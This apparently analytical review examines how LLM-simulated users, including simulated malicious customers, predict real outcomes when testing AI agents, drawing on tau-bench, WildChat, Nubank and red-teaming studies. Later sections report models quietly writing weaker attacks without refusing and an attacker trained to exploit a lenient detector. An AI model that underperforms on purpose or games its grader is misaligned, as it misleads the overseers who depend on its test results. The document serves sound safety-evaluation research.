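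The table also shows that a single index can be misleading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes very unlike a person, yet its ECE of 0.081 equals the figure for one group of people compared with another. GPT-3.5-turbo has a higher index but an ECE four times as large, so a developer who chose between them by index would get the worse forecast. Zhou and colleagues report the components separately and advise others to do the same. Even the ECE can understate a simulator's error, because errors on individual tasks may cancel out within a level of difficulty, and three human conversations per task are too few to detect this.

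Correcting a simulator's visible faults can make its outcomes less accurate. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person by releasing information gradually, varying its tone, expressing uncertainty, pushing back and showing frustration after errors. Politeness fell from 44% of turns to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6 and the ECE worsened from 0.18 to 0.29. This was one prompt and one model, so a different prompt might do better.

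The human sample is also biased, because Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen the participants' conversations and kept only those it passed, partly on whether the participant had followed the instructions with reasonable effort. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers considered acceptable. This screening probably removes some careless, confused and impatient customers, but a real shop can't screen them out. The gap between simulators and the unscreened public could therefore be wider than the table shows.

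### Hard tasks, easy tasks and chance

*Lost in Simulation*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, also uses τ-bench, but with GPT-4o as the agent. It first varies only the model playing the customer. Over all the retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by over three points, so the difference of nearly nine points is imprecise. Still, a developer who upgraded the simulator between two versions of an agent could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

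To choose tasks for the comparison with people, the researchers ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each level, 18 in all. They recruited nine groups of about 40 people each (one had 22), defined by country and, within the United States, by age and dialect. Each person attempted four tasks.

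The agent's simulated success rate on these tasks is 50% by construction, and its success rate with the American participants was 45.2%. These overall rates are less than five points apart, but the calibration error is 15.1 points because the simulator erred in both directions. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy.

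Some of this pattern would appear even if the simulated customers were perfect. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and be counted among the tasks that never succeed. Because of regression to the mean, tasks selected for extreme results will tend to give less extreme results when measured again, whoever plays the customer.

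The size of the effect depends on how the true success rates of the tasks vary. Suppose they are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A task with *s* successes in five runs then has an expected success rate of

(*s* + 1) / 7

in further runs with the same simulator. That is 14% for tasks with no successes, 57% for those with three and 86% for those with five. Averaged over the six levels, the gap between the original and the expected rates is 8.6 points. If the true rates instead cluster near 0 and 100% (a beta distribution with both parameters at one half), the average gap is 5.0 points. On these assumptions, between a third and somewhat more than half of the error of 15.1 could come from the sorting alone. Chance variation in the human results adds to it further, because the calibration error treats a deviation in either direction as positive.

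Regression to the mean explains only part of the difference. On the hardest tasks, it accounts for perhaps 14 of the 31 points. On the tasks with three successes in five, it would produce a success rate of about 57%, or slightly above 60% if most retail tasks are fairly easy, as the averages for the full set suggest. With people, the agent's rate was 39.0%. So the finding that simulated customers make moderate tasks look too easy still holds, though it depends on just three tasks. The evidence from the easiest and hardest tasks is weaker. For example, outside the United States, the agent did worse with people than with the simulator on the easiest tasks, but the sorting would produce that result anyway.

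Chance could also explain another result in the paper. The researchers told the simulated customer to limit its politeness, ran the 18 tasks five more times and found that 11 of them changed level. They took this as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt. But if the tasks' success rates were evenly spread, about 11 of 18 would change level between two sets of five runs by chance alone. If the rates were clustered at the extremes, about 10 would. The experiment needed a second set of runs with the original prompt for comparison.

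The researchers could also fix the main comparison by sorting the tasks with one set of runs and comparing people with a second, fresh set. Zhou and colleagues reduce the problem by defining difficulty as the average success rate over all their simulators, which is far less noisy than a rate from five runs. Their ECE for GPT-4o is 9.6 points, only 1.5 points above the ECE between groups of people. We would expect a result like this if the earlier figure was inflated, but it is not proof, because they used a different agent and different participants.

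The differences between groups of people are more reliable, because every group attempted tasks from the same 18, sorted in the same way. *Lost in Simulation* compares white Americans who mostly use Standard American English with Black Americans who mostly use African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. Among people aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The gap between the dialect groups remained statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, although the design can't separate dialect from race. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

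Among adults under 35 in the four countries, success rates ranged from 41.0% to 49.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and city reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and city increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. Both changes involved sorting the tasks again, so much of each may be due to chance. They are weak evidence that a name and a place are enough to simulate a population.

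### Comparing whole populations of users

A simulator can match real users on every average and still fail to resemble most of them. If half of a shop's customers are curt and half effusive, a simulator that makes every customer moderately friendly gets the average right but produces no realistic customers. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares entire distributions. Its data on real users with real aims came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. These were ordinary chats about coding and writing and did not involve an agent with tools.

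The researchers took 5,000 conversations of each type. A model summarised what each user wanted, and 24 simulators then pursued the same goals with a new assistant. Another model described the user's behaviour in every conversation, real or simulated, without mentioning the topic. The description covered how the user made requests, responded, gave background and wrote, and the function of each message, such as informing or confirming. Software turned these descriptions into vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

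Let *P(c)* be the share of real conversations in cluster *c* and *Q(c)* the share of simulated ones. The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P(c)* log [*P(c)* / *Q(c)*]

It is large when the simulator rarely or never shows behaviour that is common among people. Exchanging *P* and *Q* gives the backward divergence, which is large when the simulator often does what people seldom do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes account of both failures by comparing each distribution with their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

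JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

All three are zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose 40% of real customers are curt and 60% are chatty, while a simulator is curt 5% of the time and chatty 95%. With natural logarithms, the forward divergence is 0.56 and the backward divergence is 0.33. The forward figure is higher because the simulator's main fault is that it produces too few curt customers.

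If a simulator never produces a behaviour that real users show, *Q(c)* is zero, the forward divergence is infinite, and no reweighting can correct the forecast. Mehri and colleagues avoid infinities by adding a small constant to the shares, so readers can't tell from their figures whether a behaviour was missing or merely rare.

Any two samples of people would diverge somewhat, so the researchers set a baseline by matching each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The closest simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was at 0.246, nearly nine times the baseline. The closest on writing was UserLM-8b at 0.411, about twenty times the baseline. UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat itself, so its training data may have included some of the test conversations. The next closest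 on writing was Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.466.

The coding users simulated by Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for alternatives and pointed out errors about as often as real users did. But they rarely gave the terse, businesslike orders that many real users give, and they added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users mostly leave out.

These measurements depend on a model's descriptions of behaviour, so the researchers tested whether people could also tell the clusters apart. Given three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster, 15 annotators picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time. The ranking of simulators also barely changed with the number of clusters. However, the real users were talking to older ChatGPT models and the simulated ones to a 2026 assistant. People might behave differently with a newer assistant, so part of the gap may come from the change of assistant rather than from the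 simulator.

A simulator that does badly on one measure can do well on another. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, ranked last among the 31 simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested, partly because it struggled to follow the detailed instructions of a τ-bench task. On coding, Mehri and colleagues found it level with the best of their 24, at 0.247. A simulator that has passed a fidelity test in one setting should therefore be tested again before anyone relies on it in another.

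Combining two simulators sometimes helped a little. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation, the divergence fell to 0.226, from 0.246 and 0.248 for the two models alone. That closes less than a tenth of the gap to the real-to-real baseline. Pairing Google's gemma-4-31B-it, at 0.297, with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 0.346, which is worse than gemma alone. The results differ because, for fixed clusters, an equal mixture's divergence can't exceed the average of the two simulators' divergences, but it falls below the better one only if the simulators make sufficiently different errors.

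Most simulators do not differ much from one another. In 30% of the comparisons between pairs of simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, far smaller than the divergence between any of them and people. This weakens the common safeguard of testing an agent with several simulators. If an agent ranks first with five simulators, the five results may provide little more evidence than one, particularly if the simulators come from the same company.

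### Predicting live results

Few studies check whether a simulation predicts what happens in a working service. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), from the digital bank Nubank, is one that does. The bank's customers in Brazil use an agent to trace, block or replace bank cards, and those in the study had a real problem to solve. The simulator, Snowglobe, is a product of Guardrails AI, which employs two of the authors.

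The researchers compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of the card-delivery agent that Nubank had already released. A model checked every conversation for five kinds of failure, such as not verifying what the customer had entered. The researchers also tried a simpler simulator, in which GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer from a short description.

| Agent version | Failure score, real customers | Failure score, Snowglobe | Failure score, simpler simulator |
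|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.331 | 0.453 |
| 2 | 0.437 | 0.556 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.338 | 0.379 |
| 4 | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.457 |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but reversed the other two. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real scores, and Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, was 0.67. This is weak evidence because there were only four versions, and a random ordering would agree at least as well one time in six. Snowglobe also exaggerated the difference between the best and worst versions, which was 0.253 in simulation and 0.140 with real customers. The simpler simulator ranked the best version last. Both simulators received the same general information about the agent, so simulator design evidently matters, and using a capable model with a short prompt may produce a ranking that is worse than having none.

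Snowglobe's simulated customers produced a roughly realistic result despite their unrealistic writing, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in τ-bench. The median simulated customer typed 111 words in a whole conversation, compared with 19 for the median real customer. Seven Nubank experts, shown 100 transcripts without tool calls, correctly sorted 77 into real and simulated.

Alcobaça and colleagues then used simulation to develop a successor agent, and Nubank tested it on live customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 4.90 percentage points, and the bank's satisfaction score rose by 36.69 points. These gains don't test the simulation's forecast, because the simulation compared the winning version with earlier drafts of the successor, while the live test compared it with the old card-delivery agent, which handled a narrower range of requests. A later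 switch to another model raised the completion rate by a further 8.82 points. Here the simulation had compared the new model with the one it replaced, but it had also exposed a serious weakness in retrieving information, which the team worked on before the live test. Versions that did badly in simulation never reached customers, so nobody knows how many of them would have done well in live use.

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared individual people with simulations of them. Forty people each completed two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then repeated the tasks as each person's "digital twin", based on their survey answers, including income, habits and personality. The twins matched their human counterparts well on whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9 (a measure that combines precision and recall, with a maximum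 of 1). But only about 2% of twins chose the same product as their counterpart, and the sequences of actions had little in common.

The score of 0.9 may overstate how well the twins imitate people, because the tasks asked participants to put a suitable product in the basket. If 82% of them did so, a twin that always bought something would score 0.90 without imitating anyone. The 2% may understate the match, because Amazon sells many chairs and the same person might choose a different one a week later. A shop forecasting misuse doesn't need to predict individuals, but it does need the right mix of goals, and product choices are the closest measure of that mix in the study by Sun and colleagues. If simulated honest customers have different goals from real ones, a tester has little reason to let simulated cheats choose their own targets.

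### What carries over to malicious users

None of these studies was designed to examine people trying to cheat. The participants in the two τ-bench studies were paid to play customers from a script. They would lose nothing if the refund failed and had no reason to return the next day. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from pursuing a genuine need. Their figure of 92.7 for people therefore measures the agreement between two groups of people playing customers. The WildChat and Nubank studies used real users, which gave the researchers less control over what those users wanted.

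The errors the studies found would bias an attack success rate in different directions. GPT-4o changed its request or approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people, and simulators in general were less accusatory than people. A simulated user trying to cheat like this might drop the forbidden request at the first refusal and accept a voucher, which would make the agent look safer than it is.

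Other habits of simulated users would make the agent look less safe. At Nubank, 36.8% of real conversations contained at most two customer messages, but only 16.4% of simulated ones did. If real cheats give up that early, a simulated cheat who argues for eight turns gets chances that most real ones never use. Simulated cheats may also be more competent. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. It attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the customer alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Real cheats probably also mix up order numbers and contradict their own stories. A simulated cheat who rarely does so will succeed more often, for reasons unrelated to the agent's defences. Studies of honest customers can't show which of these effects is larger, so the net error could go in either direction.

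The attainable precision is also poorly suited to estimating misuse. When one group of people stands in for another in τ-bench, the average error at a given level of difficulty is about 8 percentage points. That is tolerable for an agent that serves honest customers successfully 64% of the time. But for the shop whose agent gives way in 15% of 500 real attempts, it means a forecast could fall anywhere from 35 to 115 incidents, when the true number is 75. If the true rate were 1%, the error would be about eight times the rate itself. A simulator could therefore match people as well as people match each other in these experiments and still be useless for forecasting rare failures. A much larger study might reduce the error, since part of it comes from having few conversations per task.

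Some differences between simulated and real users are useful in a security test. Mehri and colleagues note that a developer may want a simulator to produce adversarial or other behaviour that is rare in real data, but such behaviour lowers the simulator's score on their fidelity measure. A poor score is therefore not a reason to avoid using a simulator for stress tests.

The existing studies could be extended inexpensively by comparing people with simulators on only the τ-bench tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Zhou and colleagues' survey included an answer for cases in which the agent had refused for that reason and explained why. The comparison would show whether simulators press a forbidden request as hard as people do. The participants would still be honest and acting, but the comparison would concern refusal and persistence, which matter for misuse, rather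 than politeness, which mostly doesn't. It would not reveal the distortions that arise when a safety-trained model has to play somebody dishonest.

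## Biases that arise when a language model plays a malicious user

Developers train most language models to avoid deceit and harm, so a model playing a dishonest customer, who has to lie and want something he isn't owed, may make errors that a model playing an honest one does not. The simulator's instructions, the number of tries it gets and the judge that scores the result add further distortions. Researchers have studied these effects mostly by having models attack other models, often chat models without tools. Such experiments can show that a tester's choice changes the attack success rate, but not which choice reproduces the rate that real misusers would achieve, because no real misusers took part.

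### Softening and refusing the role

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well models play bad people in fiction. They selected 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave each model a character's profile, a scene and the instruction to perform as an expert actor. Another model then listed the moments when the performance contradicted the character's traits and gave each a penalty from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The fidelity score is

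*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*Dₘ* + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the penalties, *Dₘ* the largest single penalty and *T* the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances of error in a long dialogue.

| Moral level of the character | Mean fidelity |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

Most of the decline occurs between flawed but good characters and egoists. This matters for misuse because a customer who lies about a delivery date is an egoist in this scheme, not a villain: he wants the money and doesn't want to hurt anybody. The decline appeared whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as an actor playing the character, and switching on explicit reasoning didn't remove it.

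The decline is modest, however. With the same number of turns and the same worst lapse, a villain receives only about one extra penalty point compared with a paragon. The kind of error may matter more than the score. Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced manipulation with open aggression. In one scene, two scheming rulers should have probed each other for weaknesses, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats. An agent can probably refuse an abusive customer more easily than one with a plausible story, so the same error in an agent test would lower the attack success rate.

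Yi and colleagues attribute models' poor performance as villains to safety training. They point out that Claude models rank near the top for general conversation but did poorly as villains, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 10th of 18 and Claude Opus 4.1 16th. But the models differ in many ways besides safety training, and the two below Opus 4.1 were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max. Results for individual traits are also mixed. Negative traits received a higher average penalty than positive ones (3.41 versus 3.16), which fits the explanation, but the penalty for loyalty in moral paragons was 3.43, about the same as for manipulativeness in egoists. Testing one model before and after safety training would better isolate the cause.

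Fiction is also only indirect evidence about attackers. The fidelity score measures how closely the model resembles a written character, but an attacker only has to get the agent to act. A model that plays a liar badly may still get a refund, and one that plays him well may fail because the agent checks the delivery date. The scenes also contain no agent with a policy to enforce, and a model may already know a famous villain from its training data, but not an invented customer.

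*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from agent tests that used tasks from DTap, the platform with separate direct and indirect attacks. A program inspects the final state of the environment to decide whether an attack succeeded. After each failed attack, a model wrote a new one, either in a separate session or in the session that had just acted as the target. Both arrangements used the same underlying model and the same method of diagnosing the failure.

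When the target session wrote the next attack, refusals rose from 13.9% to 47.8% of tasks and the overall attack success rate fell from 63.2% to 46.2%. In the direct tasks, where the user is the wrongdoer, the success rate fell from 76.0% to 53.7%. Simulated customers normally run in a separate session, so they shouldn't be expected to refuse half the time. But the experiment shows that whether the same model agrees to attack can depend on the context.

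Refusals explain only part of the drop in success. With the OpenClaw framework, GPT-5.1 hardly ever refused when the attacker was separate, but it refused in 84.0% of tasks when the target session had to write the attack. With OpenAI's own agent framework, it refused in only 3.6% of tasks in that arrangement, yet success in the direct tasks dropped from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model wrote weaker attacks without refusing, but caution that they can't observe its intent. This is a serious problem for an estimate, because a tester who reads a fluent but weak attack may credit the agent with resisting it.

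Even open refusals can distort the result. Suppose the shop's tester plans 50 attempts to get an undeserved refund, where the agent complies 10% of the time, and 50 attempts to get another customer's data, where it complies 60% of the time. The simulator plays every refund cheat but refuses to play 40 of the data thieves. The remaining 60 conversations produce 5 refunds and 6 leaks. Dropping the refusals, as TACT-Bench did, gives a success rate of 18%, and counting them as failed attacks gives 11%. All 100 attempts would have given 35%. A tester who records the goal of each refused conversation can recover the 35% by calculating a rate for each goal and restoring the planned weights. No similar correction exists for attacks that the simulator weakens without any visible sign.

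### How instructions change the result

A simulator that does not refuse to play a malicious user still needs instructions, and different instructions produce different attacks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods and then reports a controlled simulation. The simulation started with five real sets of instructions for human red-teamers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (to autonomy, to the body and to the mind) and three levels of detail, from a broad area down to one specific harm, producing 45 sets in total.

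A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attack prompts from each set. The first versions failed, so the researchers used an established procedure that repeatedly revises an attack based on the target's answers. They tested every batch on five chat models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, and 20,812 of these gave usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

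The statistical analysis was a generalised linear mixed model, which separates the effects of interest from differences between groups of observations. In outline,

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = constant + detail + examples + definitions + length + *u*(area) + *u*(template) + *u*(target)

Here *p* is the probability of success, and each *u* is an adjustment that lets success rates differ between areas of harm, templates or target models. All four properties of the instructions were statistically significant. The raw success rates were:

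| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail: broad area, narrower area, one specific harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Examples: present, absent | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: present, absent | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Instruction length was the strongest predictor in the statistical model. Short instructions did better than long ones after adjustment for the other factors, but worse in the raw rates.

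In the statistical model, success also depends nearly as much on the area of harm as on which target model is tested. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by 1.31 between targets, 1.24 between areas of harm, and 1.16 between templates, after accounting for their examples and definitions. Starting from a success rate of 17%, these shifts would raise it to about 21%, 20% and 19%, respectively.

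The averages conceal larger differences between goals and targets. Narrowing the instructions from a broad area to one specific harm reduced the success rate for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%, but raised it for psychological harm from 20.7% to 22.7%. Against the large model GLM-5.2, naming a specific physical harm cut the rate from 13.9% to 5.3%, probably because the model refused the resulting requests more often. A tester can't correct for the effect of instructions with a single factor, because the same change can raise or lower success depending on the target and goal.

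The finding about level of detail is firmer than those about examples and definitions, because Feffer and colleagues varied the detail themselves, while the examples and definitions came with the templates. The apparent effects of examples and definitions rest on comparisons between five texts that differ in many other ways. The statistical model also has no term for the individual instruction set or starting prompt, although each set produced hundreds of attacks and each batch of prompts went to five targets. Outcomes that share a prompt are probably correlated, so the reported p-values understate the uncertainty. Repeating the experiment with a more capable attacker gave the same main patterns at higher success rates, so the patterns are less likely to be specific to GLM-4.7-Flash. None of the targets was an agent using tools to carry out a task.

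People and models also tend to receive different instructions. In the 228 works, instructions for a model typically assign it a role and often say it has no ethical limits, while instructions for people usually begin with an objective and frequently list forbidden actions. If a simulated attacker outperforms a human one, part of the difference may come from what each was allowed to do.

### Attacks that are too alike

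A simulator can also repeat itself. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B to attack chat models, rewarding it whenever a judge found that an attack had achieved its goal. They also measured how similar the successful attacks were. Software turned each attack *i* into a vector *eᵢ* representing its meaning, and the researchers averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the *n* attacks for a goal:

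mean similarity = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ cos(*eᵢ*, *eⱼ*), for *i* < *j*

Training raised the model's attack success rate on its training goals from 33.89% to 85%, but the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied on average. Among the trained models, the more successful ones also produced more varied attacks, so variety and success don't always conflict. Adding a reward for variety worked in one configuration, but training collapsed in another.

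This measure compares simulated attacks only with one another, so a set of attacks can appear varied and still omit the tactics that real cheats prefer. Much of the variety also came from a larger model, which had written lists of specific goals and disguises in advance that the trained model then worked into its attacks.

Simulated users who behave alike can make the estimate too high or too low. If nearly every simulated customer tells the same lie, the success rate is high when that lie works on the agent and low when it doesn't. The similarity also makes the estimate less precise than it would be with the same number of independent conversations. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 conversations and the correlation between the outcomes of any two is only 0.05. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 20 independent conversations, so a margin of error calculated as if all 1,000 were independent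 would be about seven times too narrow.

Testers often give the simulator different personas to add variety. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested this on six chat models. Their baseline was RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites harmful requests by combining categories of risk with styles of attack. They then had the rewriting model adopt a persona as well, which either the researchers wrote or a model generated to suit the request. GPT-4o wrote the attacks and judged the answers. The diversity score is 1 minus a measure of word overlap between the attacks.

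| Persona | Attack success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Expert: historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Expert: political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Ordinary user: stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Ordinary user: yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts generated for each request | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users generated for each request | 16.0% | 0.670 |

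Against the same models, the historical revisionist succeeded nearly twice as often as the yoga instructor. Changing the persona can therefore nearly double or halve a tester's estimate. The experiment does not show which persona is closer to the people who misuse these models, and two fixed personas of each type are too few to represent experts or ordinary users in general. The result may also depend on the target. The earlier *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge, and found that both ordinary-user personas did slightly better than no persona, at 13% against 11%.

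Deng and colleagues acknowledge that personas can be stereotypical and don't capture the full range of human experience. For example, "mom" appears in one of the most distinctive phrases from the stay-at-home mother's successful attacks. A fixed persona tends to repeat such details across attacks, which can lower the diversity score. Mentioning one's identity also doesn't necessarily add a new way to deceive an agent.

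In one study, researchers observed 11 practitioners who evaluate and attack AI systems at work as they wrote their own personas. Those writing in the first person were more reluctant to escalate towards harmful content than those writing about an invented character. One reported pulling back because writing "I" felt too close. The sample is small and the evidence comes from observation and interviews, but it suggests that people who only play a malicious user may soften the role too.

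### Skill, patience and the choice of goals

The biases described so far mostly make a simulated attacker weaker than real misusers or different from them. A simulator may also be better at attacking than most real misusers. Experiments show that skill has a large effect. Training more than doubled the success rate of the attacker built by Padmakumar and colleagues, and a stronger model raised the rates found by Feffer and colleagues. The training helped less on new goals, where the success rate rose from 20.87% to 29.35%, so some of the skill was specific to the kinds of attack the model had practised.

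The claim that real misusers are less skilled than the model rests on argument, not measurement. It seems plausible for customers who try to get a refund on impulse, but much less so for people who commit fraud for a living. A single skilled attacker can also share a working method with thousands of others. Any excess in the simulated user's skill would raise the estimate of misuse, but nobody can say by how much without knowing who the real attackers are.

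The effect of patience is easiest to see in individual conversations. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two simulated attacks on agent applications. In one, an ordinary member of a workplace chat group tried to get confidential details of a planned merger from an office agent. The agent refused at first and disclosed the details only after the fifth message. In the other, the attacker asked a coding agent for a secret key and used all ten of its messages without success.

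A person might have stopped much earlier in either case. If half of the remaining real attackers gave up after each failed message, only one in sixteen would send a fifth. The gap between the simulator and real people is smaller when every message has the same chance of success. If that chance is 10%, a simulator that keeps trying for up to five messages succeeds 41% of the time. People who also stop at five, but have an even chance of quitting after each failure, would succeed about 18% of the time. This dropout rate is hypothetical, because none of the experiments measured when real misusers give up. A determined attacker may also come back the next day, which a simulator limited to one conversation can't do.

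The simulator's goals are another source of error. Feffer and colleagues took theirs from a published taxonomy of harms, and both versions of the persona study took requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Padmakumar and colleagues used the goals in garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. These lists are meant to cover many kinds of harm, not to reflect how often people attempt each one. In the mixed model, changing the area of harm changes the success rate, but how much these lists differ from the goals of real misusers remains unsettled. The difference could bias the estimate in either direction, depending on how well the agent guards against the goals that are overrepresented.

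A model that writes detailed requests from a goal can also alter the goal, so that the attacker pursues something the detector doesn't look for. For this reason, Padmakumar and colleagues recorded no successes on some of their new goals, which made the targets seem safer than they were.

The estimate may also be biased if the attacker and target are the same model or come from the same company. GPT-4o attacked itself in the first persona study, and GLM-4.7 played both the attacker and the agents in GreyZone's office case. Similar training could help an attacker find wording that the target accepts, which would raise the estimate. It could also leave both models unfamiliar with a trick that people use, so the test would omit it and the estimate would be too low.

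To measure the advantage of attacking oneself, a researcher could have models A and B each attack both A and B. If *s*(A, B) is the success rate of attacker A against target B, then

family effect = ½ × {[*s*(A, A) − *s*(A, B)] − [*s*(B, A) − *s*(B, B)]}

The subtraction removes differences in the attackers' general skill and the targets' general weakness, assuming that the two add together. For example, if model A succeeds against itself 40% of the time and against model B 30%, while B succeeds 25% of the time against each, the average success rate is 32.5% within families and 27.5% across them, so the family effect is 5 percentage points. None of the studies here reports such a comparison. Padmakumar and colleagues' Qwen-based attackers generalised better to Qwen than to Google's Gemma on the goals used in training, but the pattern disappeared on new goals, and Qwen may just have been easier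 to attack. Even a perfect comparison would miss attack methods that neither model tries.

### How a test decides that an attack succeeded

A judge can be wrong even when the simulated user behaves just like a person. GreyZone is designed mainly to evaluate red-teaming services, programs that generate attacks, send them to an application and report which ones worked. It contains 46 attack scenarios in ten open-source agent applications, including a shop, a bank and an email assistant. Each scenario sets the starting state, the security policy, the attacker's goal and the actions open to the attacker, and has its own success check, called an oracle, which reads the application's records and doesn't rely on the service's verdict.

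In one scenario, a shop's agent must not issue refunds that its task doesn't authorise. The oracle looks for payments marked as refunded during the run, so it would flag a refund that the agent made without mentioning it, but not one that the agent announced and never made. A judge that reads only the conversation could get both cases wrong.

Zhou and colleagues built these checks because services grade by different criteria, and because an agent's reply may sound compliant when its actions are not. A difference between the success rates that two services report could therefore come from stronger attacks or from more lenient grading. These are good reasons to distrust a service's success rate, but GreyZone doesn't yet show how large the error is. Its published tests consist of the two conversations described earlier, both generated by one service, Promptfoo, and Zhou and colleagues give no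 error rate for Promptfoo's grader.

GreyZone also separates attacks that the agent resisted from attacks that never reached it. A tester who counts an undelivered message or an application timeout as a failed attack will underestimate the success rate.

Other studies show that judges err in both directions. In OpenAgentSafety, human annotators labelled twice as many runs unsafe as the model judge did. Padmakumar and colleagues found that garak's malware detector only checks whether an answer contains code, so it counts harmless code as a success and misses code in languages it doesn't recognise. The researchers don't report how often each error occurs.

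An attacker that learns from the judge can turn occasional errors into a systematic bias. One attacker trained on a single garak detector learned to make vague requests for code. The detector counted these attempts as successes, though the responses may not have been malicious. Repeated attempts can create a similar bias without any training. Suppose an agent never complies, a judge wrongly flags 5% of its answers, and the errors are independent. A simulator that tries up to ten times and stops at the first reported success will appear to succeed on about 40% of tasks. The judge therefore needs to be more accurate when the simulator gets more attempts.

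Checking the database solves much of this problem for refunds, bookings and payments. It helps less when the harm comes from what the agent tells the user, because a person or an automated grader must then decide whether the answer was harmful.

### Direction and strength of the biases

The table gives the likely effect of each bias on the estimated success rate of real attackers. It leaves out the share of sessions that contain an attempt, which these experiments don't address.

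| Bias | Effect on the estimate | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Softened role | Probably down | Measured in fiction; only argued for attacks on agents |
| Refusal or hidden weakening | Down | Refusal measured in agent tests; weakening inferred from lower success |
| Wording of instructions | Either way | Measured on chat models; effects of length, examples and definitions are observational |
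| Uniform attacks | Either way, with less precision | Similarity measured; missing human tactics not measured |
| Choice of persona | Either way | Measured on chat models with a few personas |
| Excess skill | Up | Effect of skill measured; gap to real misusers argued |
| Excess patience | Up | One illustrative conversation; gap to real misusers argued |
| Goals from a harm taxonomy | Either way | Effect of goals measured; gap to real goals argued |
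| Shared blind spots | Either way | Argued |
| Judge error | Either way; up if the attacker exploits the judge | Errors in both directions documented; no error rate from GreyZone |

The errors from a softened role and from excess patience could roughly offset each other, but only by coincidence, and the match wouldn't last. Suppose the simulator's patience doubles its success at obtaining refunds, from the true 10% to 20%, while its reluctance to play a data thief halves its success at stealing data, from 60% to 30%. If refunds make up 75% of attempts and data theft the rest, both the true overall rate and the estimate are 22.5%. A tester who compared only these totals would conclude that the simulator was accurate, although its estimate for each goal is off by a factor of two.

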